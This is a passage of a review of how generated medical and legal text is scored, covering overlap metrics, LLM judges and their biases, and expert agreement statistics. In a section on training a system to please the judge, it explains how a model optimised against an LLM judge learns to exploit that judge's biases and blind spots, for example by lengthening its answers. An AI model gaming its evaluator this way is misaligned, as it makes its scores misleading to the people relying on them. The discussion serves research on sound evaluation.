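| Metric | Correct paraphrase | Wrong side | Invented pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.316 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| METEOR | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GREEN | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CRIMSON | 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

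CRIMSON's order is the exact reverse of the order all three overlap metrics give. The GREEN scores hold if the model counts the absence of a pneumothorax as a finding, and counts each finding as either a match or an error. In that case, GREEN gives the wrong side and the invented pneumothorax the same score, since each is one significant error. CRIMSON's formula guarantees its order only if GPT-5.2 reads the sentences correctly.

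CRIMSON also deals with routine text. For the invented 100-word report with a lung nodule, CRIMSON would give 0 to the candidate that missed the nodule and 1 to the one that described only the nodule. ROUGE-1 ranks the two in the opposite order.

Baharoon and colleagues chose a CRIMSON score of 0 to represent a normal template, the text a radiologist might start from. A program that writes "normal" for everyone, like the one Pino and colleagues used, would score 0 for each patient with a relevant abnormality and 1 for each patient without one. Its average would equal the share of patients without a relevant abnormality, so a CRIMSON average should still be reported alongside that baseline.

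Oddly, the formula gives a higher score for a pneumothorax on the wrong side than for an effusion on the wrong side. When the reference contains only that one finding, the pneumothorax scores $1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67$ and the effusion scores 0.5, because the fixed penalty of 0.5 is smaller relative to the pneumothorax's larger weight. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit because a report with a wrong detail still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That is reasonable when a radiologist checks every report, but if nobody does, a clinician could put a chest tube into the wrong side of a patient.

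The weights and thresholds apply only to chest X-rays, and other types of scan would need new ones. CRIMSON's agreement with radiologists also fell sharply when Bologna and colleagues retested it, so a sensible formula does not guarantee close agreement.

Yang and colleagues limit the language model further in their metric, RadSEM. The model rewrites each report as a list of short sentences with one body part and one finding each, and then pairs the sentences that agree. It must not pair two sentences that can't both be true, such as "no effusion" and "effusion". Fixed code computes an F1 score from the pairs, with more weight on abnormal findings. RadSEM preferred the synonymous version to the reversed one in 597 of the 599 cases, while BLEU-4 did so in about half. But RadSEM deletes comparisons with earlier scans before scoring, so it can't penalise a report that wrongly says that fluid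 in the lungs has worsened.

### Scoring summaries with a rubric

A patient record is text, so a judge can read the source itself when scoring a clinical summary. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes PDSQI-9, a rubric for such summaries that researchers at the University of Wisconsin and the medical software company Epic adapted from an older rubric for doctors' notes. A scorer rates eight qualities from 1 to 5: whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, properly cited, and synthesised (it draws the facts together). The ninth item is a yes-or-no question about stigmatising language.

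The rubric defines each score in words. For accuracy, a 5 means the scorer can trace every statement to the notes, a 2 means one major error with an obvious falsehood, and a 1 means several. A summary that turns "denies chest pain" into "chest pain" should get a 2. Mistakes copied from the notes do not count, so this item measures whether the summary matches the notes, not whether it is true of the patient. For thoroughness, the scorer has to separate omitted facts that call for action from those that are only useful to know. Leaving out a bone density scan is serious if a specialist has asked the family doctor to order it, but less serious if the specialist has already ordered it.

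To test PDSQI-9, the team had language models summarise three to five earlier notes for each of 200 patients, from the viewpoint of the doctor about to see the patient. Seven physicians made 779 evaluations after training on shared examples.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, then had language models score summaries in place of the physicians. The judge received the patient's notes, the summary, the specialty of the intended reader and the rubric, but no reference summary. The team used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. They ran the judge seven times on each summary and compared its median scores with the physicians' medians. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini with five scored examples in its instructions.

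Both Wisconsin studies report an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is 1 when raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.867 among the physicians and 0.818 between o3-mini and the physicians. These two figures are not on the same scale, because this version of the ICC describes the average of several raters. If the coefficient for a single rater is $r$, the coefficient for the average of $k$ raters is

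$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The physicians' 0.867 covers five raters, which implies an $r$ of about 0.57. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among individual raters, was 0.575 on the same ratings. The judge's 0.818 covers two sets of medians, which implies an $r$ of 0.69, and alpha was 0.677. This comparison favors the judge because the median of seven physicians is steadier than any one physician's scores. If the physicians were all equally reliable, one physician's scores would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of six others. So o3-mini agreed with the panel roughly as well as another physician would have. Consistent with this, a further test found that replacing one physician with the judge did not significantly change the panel's ICC.

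Agreement would probably be lower in ordinary use. Half of the 200 summaries came from two weaker models that the team had instructed only to make mistakes. Raters agree more easily on which summaries are better when some are terrible than when nearly all get high ratings, as the tumour board summaries for breast and lung cancer did. This ICC also ignores constant differences, so a judge that always scored one point above the physicians would still get an ICC of 1. The scores from o3-mini typically equalled the physicians' or exceeded them by a point.

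On a second task, listing a patient's active diagnoses from a hospital progress note, the ICC fell to 0.710, equivalent to about 0.55 for a single rater. That test used 31 summaries, and the judge also received the reference list of diagnoses.

Croxford and colleagues stress that a judge can be no better than its rubric. They warn, for example, against naming a criterion "Implausible" when a score of 5 means very plausible. Narrow categories probably help too. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge and physicians using the same four categories agreed on 93.1% of an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery (kappa 0.852).

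### What the case for LLM judges rests on

Supporters argue that LLM judges accept correct paraphrases, can weigh how serious an error is, give reasons for their scores, and cost far less than experts. Researchers have tested some of these claims and mostly assumed others.

The best-established benefit of an LLM judge is the time it saves. Physicians took about ten minutes for each PDSQI-9 evaluation, while o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. Running it seven times, as in the agreement test, raises that to about two and a half minutes and 35 cents. GREEN needs about one second per report when it processes reports in batches, so the 2,347 findings sections in the MIMIC-CXR test set would take about 41 minutes, against 35 seconds for ROUGE. But these figures don't include the time needed to check the judge. The physicians' 779 evaluations took roughly 130 hours, and a new kind of document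 needs new evaluations. Hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company also need a judge that runs on their own computers, and small models judge poorly without training. Llama 3.1 8B had an ICC of 0.332 with the physicians, which training on their scores raised to 0.560.

There is good evidence that LLM judges tolerate paraphrase in radiology. RadSEM's 597 cases support this, and GREEN's scores stayed stable when Sharma and colleagues had reports reworded. Tolerance still depends on the judge, and GREEN passed only one of the three paraphrase cases in RadJudge.

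The evidence on severity is more limited. For errors that both GPT-5.2 and a radiologist had found, the two chose the same urgency category 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. The weights are a judgment, because Baharoon and colleagues developed the categories with radiologists but did not measure whether missing a pneumothorax is exactly twice as bad as missing an effusion.

GREEN can group its explanations from a whole test set and print the most typical one for each type of error. In a sample from Ostmeier and colleagues, the typical false finding is a "small right pleural effusion". This shows a developer a specific error to fix, which a BLEU score cannot do.

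Researchers mostly assume that the reasons an LLM judge gives for its scores are correct. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the output of GREEN's model with GPT-4's using BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which shows that the wording is similar but little else. In an example from Croxford and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a summary a 5 for synthesis and praised how it integrated the patient's medical themes. o3-mini gave the same summary a 2, saying the statements were only loosely grouped, and the physicians' median was also 2. Both explanations sound plausible, so a reader would have to check the patient's notes to know which to believe.

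## Biases and errors of LLM judges

An LLM judge's score depends on the judge as well as the text. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers, partly on a question set called MT-Bench. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, reports that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the choices, but that its choices also depended on the answers' length and position and on whether GPT-4 had written them. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models can recognise news summaries they wrote, and favour them. The models in both studies are out of date, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers measured the same biases, and several others, in newer ones.

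### Order of presentation

A judge has *position bias* if its choice between two texts depends on which comes first. The test is to show it each pair in both orders and count how often the choice changes.

Pakull and colleagues asked six LLM judges to compare pairs of German discharge summaries, one written by a doctor and one by a language model, and showed them each pair in both orders. The most consistent judge changed its choice between the two orders in 17% of comparisons. The least consistent, MedGemma-27B, which Google trained on medical text, changed its choice in 34%. MedGemma agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the doctor's summary came first and 30% when it came second.

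Running every comparison in both orders and counting a changed choice as a tie removes the effect of order, but it doubles the number of judgments and doesn't correct other errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts in only about half of the comparisons, and the order barely affected that rate.

### Preference for longer text

*Verbosity bias*, a preference for longer answers, varies between judges. Researchers measure it by padding an answer with filler and checking whether the judge picks the longer version. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports this preference as a score, where 0 means no preference and a positive number means a preference for length. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text, at −0.12.

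*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest medical measurement of length bias. Eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked on OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, and then each model ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer answers may have deserved some of this advantage, since completeness was one of the five scoring criteria. But completeness can't explain an experiment the paper cites, in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

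Length matters more for clinical summaries, because doctors read them to save time. Pakull and colleagues chose an LLM judge for its agreement with experts, but on summaries of clinical reports it rated succinctness 1.31 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, and thoroughness 0.48 points lower. Both errors would lead a developer who followed the scores to make the summaries longer, although the experts already found them too long.

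Researchers can set a length limit for all candidates or adjust the scores for length afterwards. Adjusting the scores also removes credit for useful detail, so a limit that matches the real task seems better.

### Preference for the judge's own output

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may really be the best. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones in the study by Ansari and colleagues, but the other judges also ranked them first on average. The team therefore kept the answer fixed and varied the judge:

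$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

A positive value means a model ranks its own answer better than the other models do. All eight models had positive values, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 1.22. With eight answers to rank and no self-preference, the models' own answers should average a rank of 4.5, but the published win rates imply an average of 3.4.

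A judge's bias toward its own answers does not always appear in rubric scores. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It scored harshly in general, but somewhat less harshly when judging its own answers.

Several obvious remedies do little to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names in their main test, and revealing them made the bias slightly smaller (by 0.09 places). When they removed the rubric, the bias was still 1.26 places. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference when judges scored by rubric, but it was weak on medical conversations. Among the texts that looked most familiar to the judge, the bias ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for programming tasks, where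 1 means no bias.

There is also a serious objection to the older measurements of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies but replaced the judge's own answer with a wrong answer from a different model. Although the judges no longer had an answer of their own to favour, their choices accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the original tests. Most of it apparently came from judges not knowing which answer was right. Ansari and colleagues' measure is less exposed to this problem, because a judge that guessed would place its own answer at random, giving it an average rank of 4.5.

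Their result has a different gap, because the physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model may rank its own answer higher because that answer includes something the others missed. It may also have learned something false about a drug, repeat it in the answer and then mark the answer as correct. Hiding names can't prevent this, because the same mistake causes both the wrong answer and the wrong mark.

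The standard remedy for same-developer bias is to exclude judges made by the developer of the model being judged. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows that this can change a conclusion. Four models answered medical questions from which part of the information had been deleted, and four judges, one from each developer, decided whether the answers showed appropriate caution. When Afrasyab excluded each model's own-developer judge, a different model appeared to be the most cautious. His test for same-developer bias compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings and gave P = 0.04, the lowest value possible with that many pairings. Because the exclusion leaves each model with a different set of three judges, some stricter than others, Afrasyab warns against treating the result as a corrected ranking.

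Excluding one developer's models as judges also does not remove any preference that all language models share. In the German study, when the order of the summaries changed, every judge was more likely to switch to the machine-written summary than to the doctor's (32% versus 2% for MedGemma). One judge, Qwen3-235B, came from the same model that wrote the summaries, but others favoured them more strongly. The experts preferred the doctor's summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while gpt-oss-120b, the judge that agreed with them best, preferred it in 66.3%.

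### Lenient, harsh and bunched scores

Afrasyab also compared his four judges with two independent clinicians on 50 answers. The judges approved 66% to 84% of the answers, and the clinicians approved 52% and 70%. All the judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but that clinician's standard is a matter of opinion, and the strictest judge approved slightly fewer answers than the more lenient clinician.

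The gap can be much larger. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiagGym, a program that generates plausible test results for a patient, such as blood counts and scan reports. GPT-4o judged whether each patient's full set of generated results was consistent. Three physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, did the same for a random sample.

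| Program that invented the results | BLEU | Consistent according to GPT-4o | Consistent according to most physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 45.97 | 96.9% | 95% |
| MedGemma 27B | 3.78 | 89.9% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.37 | 88.8% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.43 | 92.4% | 44% |

GPT-4o ranked Qwen second, while the physicians ranked it last. Qwen scored 92% with GPT-4o, which judged 863 cases, and 44% with the physicians, who judged 100. If those 100 cases were a random sample, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4o was harsher than the physicians when rating how similar the invented results were to the patient's real ones. It gave the three weaker programs about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4 from the physicians, though both ranked all four programs in the same order. A judge that is lenient on one criterion can therefore be harsh on another.

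LLM judges can also flag too many safe answers. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main judge flagged all six clinical answers that most of the physicians had called unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones. Only about one in five of its warnings was correct.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, explains why studies often miss differences in how harshly judges score. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's. Correlation, like the ICC, ignores constant differences between judges' scores.

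The remedy is calibration, in which people score a sample of texts and the researcher adjusts all the judge's scores by their average deviation from the human scores. This shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the texts stays the same. Calibration with 100 essays cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. For one judge, it reduced the share of essays that wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but 26% of all essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

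### Why equal averages do not prove agreement

A study of heart ultrasound reports illustrates what averages can hide. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 explain 60 patients' results in plain language. Two clinicians and an LLM judge, Kimi 2.5, scored each explanation for accuracy, completeness, interpretation and recommendations. The clinicians averaged 18.15 out of 20 and Kimi 18.28. Sun and colleagues call this high consistency, with no significant difference (P = .55).

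The invented scores below have the same property. Their averages are equal, so a test for a difference between the averages would give P = 1.

| Report | Clinicians | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 |
| B | 19 | 17 |
| C | 18 | 18 |
| D | 17 | 19 |
| E | 16 | 20 |
| **Average** | **18** | **18** |

The LLM judge ranks the reports in exactly the reverse order of the clinicians (Kendall's coefficient is −1). A hospital that used this judge to find the worst report would withdraw the one the clinicians ranked best.

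Sun and colleagues do not give a correlation for single reports, but their other figures allow a rough reconstruction. They used a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between two sets of scores, $\bar{d}$, by its standard error. With $n$ reports and a test result $t$, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$s_d = \frac{|\bar{d}|\,\sqrt{n}}{|t|}$$

and if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, the correlation between them is

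$$r = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - s_d^2}{2\,s_1 s_2}$$

The standard deviations are 1.36 and 1.26, and the paper's table gives $t = -0.487$ for the total score. Together these make the standard deviation of the paired differences ($s_d$) about 2.07 and the correlation between Kimi's and the clinicians' scores ($r$) about −0.24. The table's P-value of .63 fits that $t$, but the text gives .55, which would make $r$ about 0.18. With rounding, $r$ could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.3, so Kimi's scores were weakly related to the clinicians', if at all.

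Kimi's disagreement with the clinicians does not make it a bad judge. Nearly all the reports got high scores, which leaves little variation for measuring agreement, and the two clinicians may have disagreed with each other just as much. Sun and colleagues also used Kimi only to supplement the clinicians. But the data can't show that it could replace them. One report contained the incorrect inference that the patient needed a pacemaker, and the published figures do not show whether Kimi gave it a low score.

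### Prompt wording and repeated runs

Giving a judge more detailed instructions can make it worse. When Pakull and colleagues added explicit rules for each rubric criterion, the average error of all six judges increased. They suggest that the rules interfere with the meaning the model has already learned for words such as "accurate". The effect of scored examples varied by task and model. In comparisons of two summaries, examples improved all six judges' agreement with experts, by 14.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b. When judges looked for errors in letters to patients, examples raised the share of errors that one Qwen model caught by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 14.8. Each prompt therefore needs to be tested on the task it will be used for, and tested again after any change.

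Even with an unchanged prompt, a judge can give a different score on each run because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In Pakull and colleagues' study, the judges' verdicts on whether a passage contained an error were inconsistent across three runs in 6.5% to 10.3% of cases. Averaging several runs or lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls the randomness, makes scores more consistent. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs were enough for a stable score, but that averaging more did not bring it closer to the human score. Croxford and colleagues scored clinical summaries with the median of seven runs, which therefore made their judge steadier but probably not more accurate.

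### When the provider updates the model

Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of the same judges, and all five updates changed the scores significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that switched versions between two years would see a large drop in scores even if its students' writing had not got worse. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor did. During the study the provider cut off access to the older Claude Sonnet 4, so Sunkavalli could not use it for the English essays.

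*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows that when a judge model's version changes, a change in its average score is the easiest kind of change to correct. The study had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations, and the third column shows how much of the top 30% changed.

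| Update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (not significant) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% |

If an update to the judge shifts every score by the same amount, subtracting a constant corrects the scores. If it changes the order of the proposals, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones, and the researcher has to score everything again. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which leaves too little variation for a conversion to be useful.

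Mistral gave nearly all the proposals the same score, even though its written comments were specific to each one. When it only had to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. This is worrying for developers who check a judge by reading a few of its explanations, because the comments would not have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores.

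Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version of a judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of texts before using it. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five updates. Such a test can show that the judge has changed, but it can't restore a version that the provider has withdrawn. Hospitals that run an open-weight judge on their own computers can keep using the same version.

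### Errors that the judge does not recognise

The biases described so far distort judgments that the model could have made correctly, but a judge can also lack the knowledge to see that a statement is wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are better at confirming right answers than at catching wrong ones, though catching errors matters more in clinical and forensic reports.

Pakull and colleagues tested LLM judges on letters to cancer patients in which an expert had marked the major and critical errors. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of these errors, depending on the model and prompt. MedGemma caught only 13%, so medical training alone did not make a good error detector. The judge that caught 90% also raised many false alarms.

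One remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself before it looks at the candidate answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, this made judges much better at spotting wrong answers when they knew the right one, but when their own answer was wrong, they used it as the standard and marked correct answers as errors.

Giving the judge a reference should solve the problem of missing knowledge, but the reference may be wrong. Researchers have found judges that trust their sources too little and others that trust them too much:

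- *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, even though their task is to apply it. This protects against a wrong reference only when the judge happens to know better.
- *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews work in which language models put too much trust in false legal sources that looked authoritative, and larger models seemed more susceptible. In another study it covers, judges who saw earlier scores moved towards them, and telling them to ignore the scores did not stop it.

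*Judging Against the Reference* tested factual questions and does not claim that its result holds for summaries. In radiology, trusting a wrong reference is probably the greater danger. A text-only judge can recognize an implausible drug dose from its training, but it has no access to the X-ray that could contradict the reference.

### Comparisons with legal and business experts

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 250 legal questions that people in Bangladesh had asked in a Facebook group. Three licensed lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini significantly better than the other models, but LLM judges found no difference. Some answers contained invented court cases, which sound convincing to a reader who doesn't know or check the case law.

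In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The examining committee gave the models' written judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, for faults that included citing a legal provision that does not exist. Another language model's grades differed substantially from the committee's. The study illustrates the kind of mistake to expect, but three exam papers are too few to show how common it is.

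The evidence from business is more favourable to LLM judges. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 realistic management problems and evaluated the solutions of six language models. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored the same solutions, and its average scores ranked the models in the same order as the experts did. Rankings based on rubric scores agreed more closely between the judge and a single expert (Kendall's coefficient 0.48) than between two experts (0.35).

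Arnal and colleagues still conclude that the judge can't replace the experts. The judge gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04, so the judge's gap was about two-thirds larger. The researchers argue that this exaggeration also produced the high correlation, but that is doubtful because Kendall's coefficient uses only the order of the scores, which stretching a scale doesn't change. A simpler explanation is that every expert has personal tastes and makes mistakes. When two experts are compared, both people's tastes and mistakes lower the agreement, whereas a steadier judge adds fewer of its own. A judge can therefore agree with experts better than they agree with one another without understanding the problems any better.

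### Training a system to please the judge

A judge's errors become more serious when developers use its scores to train or select the program that writes the reports. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 serious errors and the judge detects 90 of them, like the best error detector in the German study. If training removes exactly those 90, ten errors remain and the same judge misses all of them, so its miss rate rises from 10% to 100%.

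A model trained on a judge's rankings can also learn to exploit the judge's other biases. If doubling the length of an answer improves its rank, the model will tend to write longer answers. Similarly, the model trained to maximise the overlap metric CIDEr did best on language metrics but did not become clinically accurate.

It is less clear how fast this happens with an LLM judge. Zhang and Yang repeatedly revised proposals in response to a judge and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. But they ran only six rounds, with no memory carried over between rounds by the judge or the reviser, whereas training a model involves thousands of steps. The usual safeguard is to train with one judge and test with another from a different developer. This doesn't catch errors that both judges miss, so the final test needs human evaluators.

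### How far the replies go

A panel of judges from different developers reduces the effect of self-preference. If one of eight judges ranks its own model's answers 1.22 places too high, their average rank shifts by only about 0.15. But a panel can't remove errors that its members share. Afrasyab's four judges agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.65), yet their agreement with the clinicians' consensus was only 0.20 to 0.43. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable gain from combining several judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another clinical comparison in which a panel of judges gave only limited improvement.

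LLM judges have been most accurate on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did four small tasks, such as extracting the diagnoses from a text and checking whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. A clinician checked the results and found a precision of at least 0.95 on every task. Outside medicine, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divided the evaluation of research reports into 44,102 small criteria, and its judge's verdicts matched human labels with an F1 of 0.893.

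*Artificial Authority*, a review of medical LLM judges, likewise finds that they agree most with clinicians when the criteria describe something observable. Agreement also varied by criterion within *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, in which a judge and two eye doctors rated 640 answers to patients' questions. For accuracy, the judge's kappa with the senior doctor was 0.788, higher than the 0.664 between the two doctors. For completeness, it was 0.436, lower than the 0.572 between the doctors. To judge completeness, a scorer has to decide what a good answer should have included, which can't be done by checking the claims in the answer.

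Fine-tuning a judge on expert scores can correct its severity and some of its ranking errors. It helped the small Llama judge that Croxford and colleagues tested, but that judge still did far worse than o3-mini, which had no such training. The benefit may also be limited to the kind of text in the training data, as it was for ClinicalBLEURT, which did well on consultation notes and failed on lists of diagnoses.

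### Compared with the errors of overlap metrics

BLEU always gives the same report the same score if the settings are the same, and anyone can check the calculation by hand to see why a score is low. An LLM judge is repeatable only if its user keeps the model version, prompt and temperature fixed, which is possible with open weights but not always with a commercial service. Even then, nobody can trace the score through the model's billions of parameters, and the written explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the score, as happened with Mistral Small 3.2. A BLEU score would therefore be much easier to explain in court.

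Some biases of LLM judges have counterparts in overlap metrics. ROUGE recall favours longer text, BLEU favours the reference writer's style, and both scores change with settings that papers often don't report. Researchers can work out these distortions in advance from the formula, but they have to measure a judge's biases for each model, prompt and type of document, and again after each update.

BLEU and ROUGE give the same scores every time they are run on the same text, but their errors can still be larger than an LLM judge's. On 32 of the business problems, ROUGE had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the experts' average rubric scores and BLEU 0.21, compared with 0.54 for the LLM judge on the full set. In the table of invented test results, GPT-4o wrongly ranked Qwen ahead of MedGemma and DeepSeek. BLEU did the same and also ranked DeepSeek ahead of MedGemma, exactly reversing the physicians'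 order.

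## Expert scoring and its limits

Researchers test BLEU, ROUGE and LLM judges against expert scores, so any flaws in those scores make the test less reliable. Expert scores are also scarce. Tran and colleagues found that humans had evaluated only four of the 14 report generators they surveyed, typically with two to four radiologists.

### What to ask an expert

| Question | What the answer captures | What it misses |
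|---|---|---|
| How good is this text, from 1 to 5? | An overall impression | Which errors it contains and how dangerous they are |
| How many errors does it contain, of which type and severity? | Where the program goes wrong | How the errors add up, and whether the text is still useful |
| Which of these two texts is better? | Small differences between programs | Whether either text is safe |
| What would you change before signing it? | The work left for the doctor | Dangerous errors that are quick to fix, and errors the doctor overlooks |
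| What would you do next, given this text? | The effect on the patient or the case | Errors that happen not to matter in the cases tested |

A rating is quick to collect but hard to interpret. Baharoon and colleagues defined every point on their RadPref scale, but a report that describes nine findings correctly and misses a pneumothorax fits both a 1 (clinically dangerous) and a 3 (partly correct with some significant errors). Two radiologists who noticed the same mistake could therefore score the report two points apart. Croxford and colleagues note in their review of evaluation methods that longer scales produce more disagreement, while yes-or-no questions penalise small errors as heavily as large ones.

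Error counts are more specific, but experts don't weigh every error equally when they judge a whole report, so Baharoon and colleagues also collected ratings.

Expert preferences can make a program look safer than it is. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, at least half of a panel of radiologists judged the generated report as good as or better than the original for 56.1% of intensive care X-rays. For X-rays without relevant abnormalities, the share was 94%. Yet Tran and colleagues, who review the same study, put the rate of clinically significant errors at 0.29 per generated report and 0.10 per original.

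The result also depends on how researchers handle disagreement between experts. Ostmeier and colleagues left out the X-rays on which their two radiologists preferred different reports, and the remaining cases were probably the easier ones.

When experts score a text by how much they have to edit it, the score depends on when they stop. Croxford and colleagues describe some experts who edit until the text is satisfactory and others who stop once it has no critical errors. The same text would need fewer changes under the second rule.

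The decisions readers make from a text come closest to what a hospital or court cares about, but tests like the BT-45 study, in which clinicians chose treatments from summaries, are rare. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) presents a metric that uses a language model to match the findings in two reports. The next step it proposes is a reader study to measure how much reading and editing time a draft saves.

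### Agreement beyond chance

Two doctors who call almost every summary safe will usually agree, even if neither reads the summaries carefully. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

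Weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters choose nearby points on a scale, and Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. The ICC compares how much scores vary between texts with how much they vary between raters of the same text.

In this invented example, two doctors judge 100 summaries from a mixed set and 100 from a set that is nearly all good.

| | Mixed set | Nearly all good |
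|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 45 | 90 |
| Both say unsafe | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **−0.05** |
| **ICC, one rater** | **0.80** | **−0.05** |
| **ICC, average of both raters** | **0.89** | **−0.11** |

The doctors agree on 90% of the summaries in both sets, but in the second set each flags five summaries that the other doesn't. Kappa is low there because they never agree that a summary is unsafe. Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently, would be 0.89 for the second set. It describes the doctors' agreement on the typical summary well, but it would mislead a hospital that wants to find the unsafe ones.

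*A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this pattern. Pairs of evaluators listened to 55 consultations and rated the generated notes. On internal consistency they gave identical scores for 87.3% of the notes, but kappa was −0.05, because 99% of all ratings were 4 or 5. Khan and colleagues prefer the average gap between evaluators, which was 0.36 points. That is a fair measure of how similar the scores were, but it doesn't show that the evaluators could tell a better note from a worse one. The evaluators also reviewed a note again whenever their scores differed by two points or more, which helps explain why nearly all the scores were within a point of each other.

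In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of resident doctors rated summaries of 31 phone calls about heart attack patients. They gave the same score 62% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.19.

An ICC can also be much higher than the agreement between two people. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians checked 30 summaries of discharge letters. The ICC for all questions was 0.945, but the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was only 0.36. Deschepper and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the layout questions, which nearly everyone answered "yes".

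A simpler explanation is that the ICC describes the average of all 31 clinicians. The formula used for the physicians who tested PDSQI-9 converts the ICC of 0.945 to 0.36 for a single rater, which matches the median kappa. For questions about content, the ICC of 0.908 becomes 0.24, which matches the Fleiss' kappa of 0.240 for whether the content was correct. The ICC for the overall rating was 0.776, which implies only about 0.10 for one clinician, so a hospital that asked a single clinician for an overall rating would learn very little about which summaries were better.

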